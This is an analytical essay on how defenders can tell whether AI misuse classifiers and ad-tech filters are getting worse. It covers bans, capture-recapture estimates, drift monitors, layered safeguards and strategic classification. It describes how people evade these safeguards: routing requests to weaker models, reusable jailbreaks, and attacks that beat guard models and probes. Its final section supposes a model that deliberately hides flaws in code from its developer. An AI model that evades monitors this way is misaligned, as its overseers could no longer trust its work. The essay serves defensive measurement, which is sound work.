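Banning accounts after a day instead of a month multiplies the distiller's costs by 30. It makes almost no difference to a person who needs 20 answers in one afternoon, because they would pay for one account either way. Fast bans therefore work best against users who, like content farms, depend on volume. To stop someone with a few dangerous questions, a company has to rely mainly on blocking the answers or checking the person's identity before granting access.

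An attacker can also steal an account instead of opening one. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a customer's API key, a code that lets software use Claude at the customer's expense, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Like a lapsed domain, a stolen account comes with a legitimate history, but its real owner may suffer when the company intervenes. In August 2026 Anthropic began locking users out of accounts whose login sessions malware had stolen, according to *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026).

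Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so it can act against them together. When it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. OpenAI blocked new registrations as well as banning existing accounts when it acted against a scam operation in Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company banned a cluster of accounts that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel. OpenAI began by investigating AI-generated social media posts, so evidence from outside the chatbot can help a company find misuse inside it.

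These reports show that companies can find large networks, but they don't show how well bans work on average. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, so an operator who returned within days may be unusual. To judge that, we would need to know how many exchanges a typical account completes before a ban and what share of banned operators return. Only the companies have the records to estimate these figures, and even they can't count operators who return unrecognised.

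Some customers use Claude under zero-data-retention agreements, so Anthropic doesn't keep their conversations. This protects confidential business information, but it also prevents Anthropic from looking back for patterns of misuse. Users of the research platform kept reaching Claude through partners with such agreements after the May ban. A classifier can still check these customers' responses as Claude writes them, and catching misuse the first time matters more because Anthropic can't review the conversations later.

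### Moving to an easier target

A request that Anthropic's classifier blocked led to the discovery of the research platform. The request concerned a grant application for work that would make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. After the ban, the platform's developer added a feature that sent biology questions to more permissive models from other companies, and wrote an automated test to check that questions Claude would normally refuse didn't reach it. The researchers may therefore still have gotten an answer despite the classifier.

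Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, made a similar switch. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to distil the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up after stronger safeguards degraded the results. Its employees moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. This is some of the best evidence that safeguards on a recent model affect real adversaries, because Zhipu changed its plans and Anthropic could see why.

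Anthropic also found no misuse of Fable or its restricted sibling, Mythos, between December 2025 and August 2026, apart from one distillation case. This is weaker evidence because Fable came out partway through that period, the public can't use Mythos, and the count excludes any cases the company missed.

In a third case, a researcher outside the United States used Claude for work on dangerous strains of bird flu, but only through Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic concludes that the safeguards on its stronger models forced the researcher to use the weaker ones, and estimates that Claude provided mostly clerical help. This case is harder to interpret because the researcher might have chosen those models for their low price, though Anthropic would still have avoided giving more capable help.

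When a user moves to another model, the benefit to society depends on how good the next-best model is. AISI reported in its review of models up to October 2025 that the best open models, which people can download and run without a company's classifiers, were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. By that estimate, a perfect safeguard on the best closed models would delay access to a dangerous skill by less than a year. AISI argues that governments and companies can use such a delay to prepare, for instance by strengthening other defences.

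Classifiers also let some worrying work through by design. Anthropic's biological classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons of mass destruction. It mostly allowed two toxin research projects that could lead to either painkillers or poisons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify an expert's intent in such cases, and that only vetted users should get its most advanced biological capabilities. Limiting access to vetted users is similar to the approved lists that some ad exchanges use.

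Resellers and open models are already helping attackers, according to the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre. On November 24, 2026, the agency warned of "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It added that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary security measures would have prevented nearly all of them.

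The warning doesn't show how many of these attackers had first tried a guarded model, so we can't tell how much of the rise comes from people whom classifiers or bans drove away. An AI company's own records can't settle this either, because the company sees only the misuse of its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this point in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, and suggests that the most capable attackers may choose other models precisely to avoid being watched. Evidence from victims could help show whether hackers who disappear from a company's records have stopped or switched to other models.

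## How can a defender tell that a filter is getting worse?

When somebody gets past a filter, it raises no flag, so the company running it has no record of the mistake. Suppose users make 1,000 forbidden requests in a month and a classifier catches 900. The next month it catches 600. The company can't tell from the number of flags alone whether users made only 667 forbidden requests and the classifier still missed 10%, or they made 1,000 again and it missed 40%.

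Defenders can have people read a random sample of what the filter let through. This can work for AI slop. If 2% of the pages that passed are slop, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20. But it is impractical for rare misuse. If a classifier misses 5 dangerous requests in a million, as in the earlier example, reviewers would have to read about 200,000 items to find one. Defenders therefore also need indirect methods, all of which depend on assumptions that an evader may break.

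Filters can get worse even when nobody is targeting them. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first but 5.5% nine months later. The researchers assumed that attackers weren't adapting to this detector, so a detector that attackers could test might get worse faster.

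Retraining the detector every week on its own labels cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This worked because new jailbreaks mostly resembled old ones. If the detector labels a completely new kind of jailbreak harmless, retraining on that label could make the mistake harder to correct.

### Planting test items

A defender can send a filter items known to be bad and count how many get through. *PhishFarm* did this with phishing sites, which imitate real companies to steal passwords. The researchers put 2,380 live phishing sites on new domains, each with one of six evasion techniques based on real criminals' tools. They then reported the sites to anti-phishing organisations and measured whether, and how soon, web browsers blocked them.

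One round of tests measures a filter at only one point in time, so Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020), in *PhishTime*, ran six rounds over nine months, with 2,862 new sites. Planting test sites can also reveal high miss rates that the flags alone would not show. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal*, tested the companies behind a service that checks web addresses with many scanners at once, and even the best companies missed 30% of the planted sites.

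A small test can easily miss a real decline. If m is the true miss rate and the test has n items, the typical sampling error is

standard error = √(m(1 − m) / n)

With 200 items and a miss rate of 5%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. If the miss rate doubled to 10% by the next test of 200 items, the defender would have only about an even chance of distinguishing the increase from random variation. With 2,000 items in each test, the defender could usually detect even a rise from 5% to 7%.

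If a company tests its filter on the same items every month, its developers may end up training the filter on them, and the score will improve even if the filter doesn't. If it replaces them all, a change in the score may only mean that the new items are harder. It could keep one secret set for comparison and add a separate set of recent evasions each month. When people attack the filter by hand, their time, skill and tools should also stay similar from one test to the next, since automation can change how many vulnerabilities they find per query.

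The main weakness of planted tests is that they measure only the techniques the tester thought of. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a guard model, a language model trained to judge prompts and responses. One automated attack beat the guard model in 3% of attempts, while another beat it in 19% despite trying only about a thirtieth as many prompts. A company that had tested only the first attack would have badly underestimated its miss rate.

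A defender can look for unknown techniques by testing suspicious prompts from real traffic. Piet and colleagues' software separated a suspected jailbreak from the question it came with, attached it to questions already known to be harmful, and checked whether the model answered. The software missed more jailbreaks than the retrained detector did (4.1%), but found some new kinds that the detector missed.

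### Comparing what two detectors catch

Another method uses two detectors to estimate how many bad items both missed. It is called capture–recapture because biologists use it to count animals. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012), the method dates from an 1896 attempt to count fish migrating into a Danish fjord and applies to any search by two people or systems.

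Suppose detector A catches 600 bad items, detector B catches 500, and 300 of these are the same items. A therefore caught 300 of B's 500, or 60%. If the detectors work independently, A should also have caught about 60% of all the bad items, so its 600 catches imply a total of 1,000. In general, if n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each detector caught and m is now the number both caught, the estimated total is

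N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Together the detectors caught 600 + 500 − 300 = 800 different items, so about 200 got past both. The defender can repeat this estimate every month without knowing in advance which items are bad.

The table shows how the estimate can fail. The first row is the example above, and the others change one assumption at a time.

| Situation | A | B | Both | Estimated total | True total | Estimated missed | Truly missed |
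|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent detectors | 600 | 500 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 300 extra items that neither can detect | 600 | 500 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 200 | 500 |
| 300 of the original items become undetectable | 420 | 350 | 210 | 700 | 1,000 | 140 | 440 |
| Half the items easy, half hard | 500 | 500 | 410 | 610 | 1,000 | 20 | 410 |

In the second row, the 300 extra items don't change any of the counts, so they can't change the estimate. The third row is worse for the defender. Evaders have found a trick that beats both detectors and used it on 30% of their items. The defender's estimate of total abuse falls by 30%, and the estimated share that both detectors miss stays at 20%, although the true share has risen to 44%. The company might conclude that its filters still work as well as before and have deterred some abusers.

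In the last row, each detector catches 90% of the easy items and 10% of the hard ones. The detectors are independent within each group, but they tend to catch the same easy items, so the overlap is large and the estimate is far too low. If the defender can tell the groups apart, it can apply the formula to each and add the results, which here gives the correct total of 1,000. *drpop* (2021), a paper on software for such estimates, makes a similar assumption of independence among items with the same known characteristics. But the defender would need to know what makes an item hard, and it may not know this when the evasion technique is new.

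AI detectors are unlikely to make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Buying a second detector from a different company may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge.

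If detectors tend to catch the same items, the estimate is a lower bound on the total. It can be too high if they tend to catch different items. For example, a detector that reads text and one that counts ads may catch different kinds of bad pages, which makes the overlap too small. False alarms also inflate the estimate if they add to one detector's count but not to the overlap. Applied to the IAS and Oracle flags described earlier, the formula gives 282 bad cases, 66 of them missed by both, but these figures are reliable only if every flag was correct and the vendors were independent.

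Phishing researchers have tried this method on adversaries who hide. Weaver and Collins, in *Fishing for phishes* (2007), compared two collections of phishing reports. Each collection might favour certain kinds of phishing, and one criminal could produce many addresses, so the researchers grouped related attempts into scams before estimating the total. An AI company might similarly count linked accounts as one operation.

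With a third detector, the defender can model some of the dependence between pairs of detectors, but must still assume something about the items that all three missed. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that different assumptions can fit the same data equally well and give arbitrarily different totals. They advise publishing no estimate if no assumption is justified.

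### Watching for a change in scores

A defender can also compare a classifier's recent scores with its scores from a period when it worked well. This requires no labels or second classifier.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures the largest gap between two distributions:

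D = largest value of |share of recent scores at or below x − share of reference scores at or below x|

If 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.5 but only 65% of the last 100 scores are, D is at least 0.30. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold, which Leong set using streams of harmless prompts.

The main experiment had 800 runs, with 20 random repetitions for each combination of four classifiers, five kinds of change and two window sizes. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts of a new kind, mostly harmful. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run, but Leong counted only 694 (86.8%) as valid detections. In the other 106, the monitor raised an alarm before the switch, on a matching stream with no switch, or both.

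The table gives the false-alarm rates and the average number of new prompts before an alarm, for two of the five kinds of change.

| Classifier | False alarms on harmless streams | Delay for reworded harmful prompts | Delay for prompts with attack strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.5% | 28 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 2.0% | 35 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 70 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 8.0% | 86 | 28 |

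These delays are short, but the test made detection easier by switching the traffic all at once from harmless to mostly harmful, at a point Leong had chosen. The monitor would raise an alarm after such a change even if the classifier flagged every harmful prompt correctly. The 86.8% therefore measures how well the monitor detects a change in traffic, not how well it detects a drop in the classifier's accuracy.

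Real changes would usually be much smaller. In a simulation based on DeBERTa's scores, the new prompts had to make up at least 20% of traffic before the monitor detected them in 80% of trials. Another test, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate when they made up 4%, although Leong's results conflict on how many false alarms it raises in varied traffic. If only 100 requests in a million are dangerous, only 0.01% of the scores would change even if every attacker switched to a new technique.

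The monitor did worst when attacks on the classifier had succeeded. Leong collected 22 prompts with attack strings that had made DeBERTa label harmful requests as safe. The monitor raised no alarm in 38 of 40 runs, because a successful attack gives a harmful prompt the same low score that a harmless one gets.

Comparing the scores of two classifiers worked better. Of 49 attack prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe, Llama Guard 3's score differed enough to raise an alarm on 37, and Text-Moderation's on 46. But these attacks targeted only DeBERTa. In a separate test, Leong attacked two related classifiers together, with full access to both. Both had originally scored 13 prompts as unsafe, and the attack changed both scores to safe on 6 of them.

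Harmless changes in traffic can also set off the monitor. When Leong replaced uniform test traffic with a mixture that included code and creative writing, false alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic brought them down to 2.6%. A company that launches a writing tool might therefore need to recalibrate its monitor before the alarms are useful again.

Some failures are much easier to detect. When Leong limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens per answer, they used up the limit on hidden reasoning, and none returned a safety score in any of its 100 tests. If the surrounding software fills in a default score, nobody may notice. A defender can catch this failure by counting blank answers.

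### Estimating when the classifier is wrong

A score gives only the classifier's final verdict, but the classifier's internal activations may contain information that the score omits. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) uses that information to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong.

One method trains two probes on examples labelled under a company's own policy, one for items the classifier called safe and one for items it called unsafe. The signs of error may differ between the two groups, because errors in the first are all missed violations and errors in the second are all false alarms. The system reverses any verdict that a probe estimates is more likely wrong than right.

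The estimates can also show that a filter is getting worse. If the probe is accurate and gives 10,000 "safe" verdicts an average error probability of 2%, about 200 of them are misses. If the average rises to 5%, about 500 are. The actual monitor counts verdicts that look doubtful and raises an alarm if they stay more common than in normal traffic.

Sandoval and Topcu tested the method with three classifiers on two datasets. It caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed. Where it caught the largest share, the proportion of acceptable items blocked also rose, from 1.8% to 8.8%. But in three of the six combinations of classifier and dataset, the method reduced false alarms as well. Sandoval and Topcu took the correct answers from an AI judge, whose labels mostly agreed with those of human reviewers.

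To test the monitor, the researchers gradually added a category of harm that the probes had not been trained on, until it made up 30% of traffic. They did this ten times for each of ten categories. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic, by which point about 420 items from it would have arrived. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs with normal traffic.

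A monitor that watched only the classifier's scores also detected all 100 changes, typically at 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in the 90 normal runs. The internal estimates gave slightly earlier warnings but were not clearly better for detection. Nobody was trying to fool the classifier in these tests, which may explain why watching scores worked much better here than on Leong's attack prompts.

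The probes are more useful for repairs. After each alarm, the researchers labelled fresh items and retrained the probes. In 79 of 100 cases, the system then met its earlier standard to within five percentage points, usually after 600 labels or fewer. But the retrained probes caught more unsafe items than the old ones in only 44 of those 79 cases, so some of the repairs may have fixed very little.

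Repeated repairs can also make the monitor less sensitive. After each repair, the researchers added the new category to the monitor's definition of normal traffic. In two of five sequences, a later category then raised no alarm. A company that keeps updating its definition of normal may gradually stop noticing abuse.

The method requires access to the classifier's internals, which a company that rents a classifier may not have. It also hasn't been tested against an attacker who tries to fool the probes. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a different kind of probe, which used a chatbot's activations to detect harmful prompts. It blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but none of the prompts from an attack designed to account for the probe.

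### When a second filter helps

A company that finds its filter failing may add another one. If the two filters have miss rates a and b, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = a × b + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Two filters that each miss 10% would together miss 1% if their misses were independent, but 6.4% if their misses had a correlation of 0.6. The second filter still helps, but far less than the company might expect from testing each filter separately.

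Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. They attacked each safeguard separately and then in combinations. Without any safeguards, 74% of attacks succeeded.

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded | Predicted from separate tests | Strongest safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different pairs | 66–76% | 59–67% | 65–73% |
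| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The combination of six safeguards did better than its strongest member, but by less than half as much as predicted. When all seven were combined, the guard model accounted for nearly all of the effect.

Shared blind spots explain only part of this. Four of the seven safeguards blocked almost none of the attack prompts, so they could add little to any combination. Some requests were also easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard was in place, like the easy and hard items in the capture–recapture example. When the researchers accounted for how often the unprotected model answered each request, the correlation between the safeguards other than the guard model fell by 71%.

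The extra layers also made the system less useful to honest users. The full set refused 83% of harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, compared with 8% for the model alone. The rate expected from separate tests was 60%.

Layering filters can still help despite these results, as Anthropic's combination of a probe and a small classifier showed. Before adding a filter, a company should test how many of its current filter's misses the new one catches, then attack the two together.

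Using several filters in sequence can also hide the fact that one is getting worse. If an early filter stops working but a later one catches what it misses, the company's overall results won't change until somebody evades the later filter too. The company can detect the failure by sometimes running every filter on the same items and recording each verdict, even when one filter would have been enough to block the item.

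### What a company should publish

An outsider can't tell from a single accuracy figure whether a filter is getting worse. A company should publish its miss rate for each test date, along with the number of test items and the false-positive rate. Without the false-positive rate, a filter could appear to improve just because the company lowered its threshold and blocked more honest users. The company should also say when it changed the filter, and report results for old and new evasion techniques separately, because good results on hundreds of old techniques can hide a failure on one new one.

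The company should also say who wrote or collected its test items, whether the filter's developers had access to them, and how much time and money the attackers had. If it estimates misses from the overlap between two detectors, it should publish how many items each detector caught and how many both caught, and explain why it thinks the detectors are independent.

The time between a new evasion and its fix can matter more than the miss rate on old techniques. Suppose people make 1,000 forbidden requests a day. Every 90 days a new technique appears, and 200 of each day's requests use it successfully until the company fixes the filter. For simplicity, suppose each filter's usual miss rate applies to the other 800 requests, and to all 1,000 after the fix.

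| Filter | Usual miss rate | Days to repair | Average miss rate over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 60 | 14% |
| B | 5% | 2 | 5.4% |

Filter A would score better on a test of old techniques but would let through more than twice as many requests. Anti-phishing groups already treat this kind of delay as a basic measure. APWG's *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring* describes a project to track how quickly blocklists respond to reports of phishing sites.

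The company should measure the time from the technique's first successful use, not from when it noticed the technique. It may have to estimate that date by searching old records, which it can't do for customers whose conversations it doesn't keep. It should therefore also publish the time from discovery to repair, and say how many cases have no known start date. It can wait until after the repair to describe a technique, so that people don't learn how to use it from the report.

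## When does evidence from advertising carry over to AI monitoring?

Quick repairs help defenders in both fields, but a content farm and a person who wants help with a weapon have very different aims and means. We can compare them using strategic classification, a theory of how people behave when they know a classifier is judging them. In its models, a defender chooses a classifier, and an evader then changes what the classifier examines if the gains outweigh the drawbacks. A finding about content farms should carry over to AI users if they face similar gains and drawbacks and can learn about as much about the filter.

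### A game between a filter and an evader

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that chooses students by the number of books in their homes, because children from homes with many books tend to do better. Once parents know the rule, they can buy large numbers of books that nobody reads.

Suppose an evader starts with an item x, such as a web page or a prompt, and can change it to x′. Let G be the gain from getting past the filter and C(x, x′) the cost of the change. The evader picks the version that maximises

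G × pass(x′) − C(x, x′)

where pass(x′) is 1 if the filter lets x′ through and 0 if it doesn't. An evader whose original item would fail therefore changes it only if some version that passes costs less than G. The defender picks the filter that will make the fewest mistakes after everyone has responded in this way.

For example, suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, a book costs $5, and a place is worth a little over $500 to every family. Parents will buy up to 100 books to get a place, so the school can ask for 200. A family that already had 100 will buy the rest, but a family with 99 would have to spend more than a place is worth. The school admits the right children, but some of their families have had to spend up to $500 on useless books.

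This solution requires the school to know what a place is worth and what books cost. Even with that knowledge, the best filter can be very hard to compute. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for some kinds of cost, but proved that, in general, no efficient method can come close to the best filter unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to filters that are only locally best, under a similar assumption. An AI company can use the theory to see which quantities matter, but it can't expect to calculate an ideal classifier.

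Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues had already tested a similar model on spam in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). The spammer gained 20 units for getting a message through and lost one for each added word, so adding words was worthwhile only up to about 20. An ordinary statistical filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages when the spammer left them unchanged, and all 481 when the spammer added words. A second filter, designed to anticipate the added words, missed only 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the second filter missed 164.

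This recovery is close to a best case, because the improved filter was designed with knowledge of the spammer's costs and strategy. When both sides continued to adapt, the filter's results kept switching between two levels. The innocent words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they began to look innocent again.

### What each evader gains and pays

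Evidence about content farms should carry over much better to people who misuse AI in volume than to someone who wants instructions for one attack. A farm makes so little from each visit that a fairly small cut in income can ruin it. Many people who misuse AI also depend on volume, including spammers and companies that distil a rival's model. But someone planning an attack may value a single answer so highly that no realistic cost would deter them. To stop that person, the AI provider has to make success very unlikely or more expensive than they can afford. Any evader also gains less from getting past the monitoring if an open model would answer almost as well.

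Changing an item to get it past a filter often damages it. Hardt and colleagues point out that a spammer who removes a link to malware defeats the purpose of the message. AI users who disguise a request can likewise get a much worse answer, as Anthropic's tests showed. Slop loses nothing by passing the usual checks for bots and hidden ads, as its good scores in TAG's study suggest. Evidence from slop therefore applies to filters that people can pass while giving up almost nothing. It probably exaggerates how easily people can get past a classifier that forces them to write in code, but it may be a good guide to checks that a user can pass with a lie that doesn't make the answer worse, such as a claim to be a doctor.

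Getting caught can add to the cost. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, model a defender who can audit people as well as classify them. Faking doesn't pay if

chance of detection × loss if caught ≥ what faking saves over the best honest option

In one example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a report of their assets at a cost of 0.2, so faking saves 0.4. An applicant caught faking loses 2, which includes both the missed acceptance and the penalty. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected loss is 0.1, which is less than the saving, so the applicant fakes the report. At 40%, the expected loss rises to 0.8, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

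An AI user who would lose only a $5 account has little reason to fear a ban, even if detection is certain. The AI company can give users more to lose by checking identities, so that banned users can't easily return, or by reporting serious cases to the police. An ad exchange does something similar when it closes a farm's seller account.

Severe penalties also harm people whom the classifier flags by mistake. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a company that doesn't bear this harm will prefer severe penalties and little checking, although milder penalties and more checking would be better for society. By analogy, an AI company could save money by banning accounts on weak evidence and hiring few people to hear appeals, but this would harm its honest customers.

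### What each evader can learn

In the simple model, the evader knows exactly how the filter works. Lowd and Meek call this unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* and study an evader who has to probe the filter to learn how it works. They describe efficient ways to do this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. Keeping the classifier secret therefore gives only limited protection if an evader can see its decisions.

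Farms get regular feedback through their income. Many small publishers sell ad space through Google's AdSense programme, which typically updates their earnings every few hours, according to Google's *My reports change during the course of the day*. The early figures can be too high. *Clicks and earnings removed from your reports* explains that Google subtracts invalid clicks later and that changes are especially common in the first 48 hours.

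Google also gives publishers more direct help. Since November 2025 they have been able to see how much they earn from content on which Google has restricted ads, according to PPC Land's *Google adds policy insight tools to AdSense reporting on June 27*. A separate tool shows which page broke the rules and how to fix it, according to Brown, Zippel and Radicev on Google's AdSense blog. Honest publishers need this information to correct mistakes, but a farm's operator can use it too. It covers only Google's own rules, so if a verification vendor marks down a farm's pages, the operator may see only a drop in income.

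A chatbot user who gets a refusal learns within seconds that a particular request failed. A refusal is a much clearer signal than a change in a day's income, so the advertising record probably understates how quickly people can learn to get past an output classifier. It probably overstates how quickly they can learn to get past a usage classifier, because the company can flag an account silently and ban it weeks later, and the user may never find out which of several hundred requests led to the ban. The drawback is that the user may keep getting answers in the meantime.

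AI users may also find it harder to tell whether they have succeeded. A farm knows it has passed the filters when it gets paid. A novice who gets instructions out of a model may be unable to tell whether the disguise has made them unusable. An expert could often tell, but would also need less help.

### What each defender sees and controls

An AI developer can examine the whole exchange and the model's activations, while a brand-safety vendor may have only a page or a domain name. Evidence about false addresses and copied ads.txt files therefore applies less to output classifiers than to account checks, where the developer, like the vendor, has to rely on what outsiders claim.

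The developer also controls the model that produces the harmful text. It can train the model to refuse a request, or it can remove dangerous material from the training data, so the classifier isn't the only safeguard. DoubleVerify can't retrain the model that writes a content farm's articles.

### Who adapts faster?

Which side has to anticipate the other can depend on how quickly each adapts. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers can tune their messages to it. But if it retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages only once a week, they gain little by beating the current version and have to choose messages that will still get through after the filter has reacted. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that a defender can reverse the usual order and make evaders move first just by updating faster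 than they do. In one common type of classifier, both sides did better when the evaders had to move first.

In advertising, the farms often seem to adapt faster than the companies that filter them. IAS publicly identified slop sites as a threat in July 2025 and made its tool for avoiding them generally available in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *AI slop wins premium grades 70% of the time* (2026). At that point the tool covered only English text on the open web. IAS took those ten months to develop a product, and it may not need as long to fix a known weakness. Still, on the earlier illustrative figures, a farm can recover the price of a replacement domain in a day.

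An AI company could plausibly repair its filters much faster. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that adds newly discovered jailbreaks to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours. This is a plan rather than a measured result. Fast retraining also works only on evasions the company has noticed.

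### Many small losses or one success

An advertiser's losses rise in proportion to the filter's misses. If 2.4% of a $1,000,000 budget goes to slop, the higher of TAG's two estimates, the advertiser wastes up to $24,000. For an AI company, a single success may do most of the damage. If each attempt has a chance q of succeeding and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

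If q, the chance that any one attempt succeeds, is 1 in 10,000, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts will succeed. The table compares advertising and AI monitoring as their filters improve.

| Filter | Advertiser's waste | AI success in 1,000 attempts | In 10,000 attempts | In 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $24,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Half as many misses | $12,000 | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
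| A tenth as many misses | $2,400 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Halving the misses always halves the advertiser's waste, but it barely reduces the chance of an AI success if attackers can make 100,000 attempts. The AI company therefore also needs to limit the number of attempts. If it bans each account after k attempts and a new account costs a dollars, then

average cost of one success = a / (k × q)

If each account is banned after five attempts, an attacker needs about 2,000 accounts on average for each success, which costs $10,000 at $5 an account and $100,000 at $50. The price of an account probably matters more to this attacker than the price of a domain does to a farm, because doubling it doubles the cost of every success. The farm in the earlier example makes $12.50 a day from a $12.50 domain, so if the price of a domain doubled, each site would only have to survive for two days instead of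 one to break even.

The average can be misleading, though. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. At $50 an account, $30,000 would buy 600 accounts and allow 3,000 attempts, which gives about a 26% chance of success. If ten people each spent that much, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 95%.

Time may also be a bigger obstacle than money. Clymer and colleagues propose letting testers continue after they would have lost an account, then adding the time it would take to replace the account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks. If each replacement took three hours and a tester would have needed 40, the company would add 120 hours to the tester's result.

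Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who finds a wording that works can usually reuse it until the company fixes the weakness. If every success required a fresh search, 20 answers would take about 40,000 accounts. With a reusable method, the first answer would take about 2,000 accounts and the other 19 would take almost no more. The attacker could also sell the method and so split the cost of the search among many buyers. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper therefore buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. The price of a working jailbreak would also be a useful measure of a classifier's strength, since it reflects what evasion costs in practice.

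The assumed chance of 1 in 10,000 was not measured either. Cunningham and colleagues found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 queries to their final system. With a limit of five queries per account, that search would have needed about 39,600 accounts. But someone who needs only one partial answer may succeed much sooner than a tester looking for a method that works on most questions.

### Is advertising the wrong comparison?

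A sceptic could reasonably reject the whole comparison, because farm operators will give up a business that loses money, while a terrorist may keep going regardless of losses. The evidence that filters cause farms to adapt is also weak. DoubleVerify didn't show that AutoBait's operators had learned anything from the exposure of Synthetic Echo a year earlier, and Adalytics made no claims about causes or intent.

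Much of the evidence from advertising also comes from companies that sell protection. Nagornov and colleagues end their account of AutoBait by assuring DoubleVerify's clients that they are "fully protected". Finally, researchers can test AI classifiers directly, so they may not need an analogy with advertising.

Lone attackers have different motives from farms, so evidence about farms shouldn't be applied to them. The difference matters much less for scammers and distillers, who, like farms, want volume at a low price. Commercial bias matters less where outsiders can check the evidence, as with AutoBait's published code, or where academics collected it, as with the studies of dark pools and of disagreement between vendors.

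The weak causal evidence is a more serious problem, because it means we can't use the advertising record to predict how quickly an AI classifier's miss rate will rise. We can still use the record to find mistakes in measurement, since these don't depend on anyone's motives. For instance, survivorship bias can distort a sample of chatbot requests as easily as a sample of web pages.

Direct tests give better evidence about a particular classifier, but they also have problems. In a talk to AI alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a computer-security specialist said researchers had written over 9,000 papers in ten years on images altered to fool classifiers, with very limited progress. One published defence seemed to work until the speaker changed a single character in the code that tested it, and the classifier's accuracy under attack fell to 5%. The speaker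 could check a defence for images in two days, but doubted that anyone knew how to do the same for a language model. Paid testers also have only weeks or months to look for weaknesses, while farms have had years and earn a steady income from finding them.

An AI company could test the analogy by making accounts more expensive. Misuse that requires thousands of accounts should then fall much more than misuse that requires only one. If both fell by about the same amount, evaders would not be responding to costs as the model predicts. The company would need to check that the misuse had really fallen and had not just become harder to detect.

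### When the evader is the AI model

So far the evader has been a person, but a company may also use classifiers to catch a model that is hiding something from the company itself, such as a flaw the model deliberately put in code. Advertising provides almost no evidence about this case, because the operators of content farms decide how to get past the filters and their language models only write the articles.

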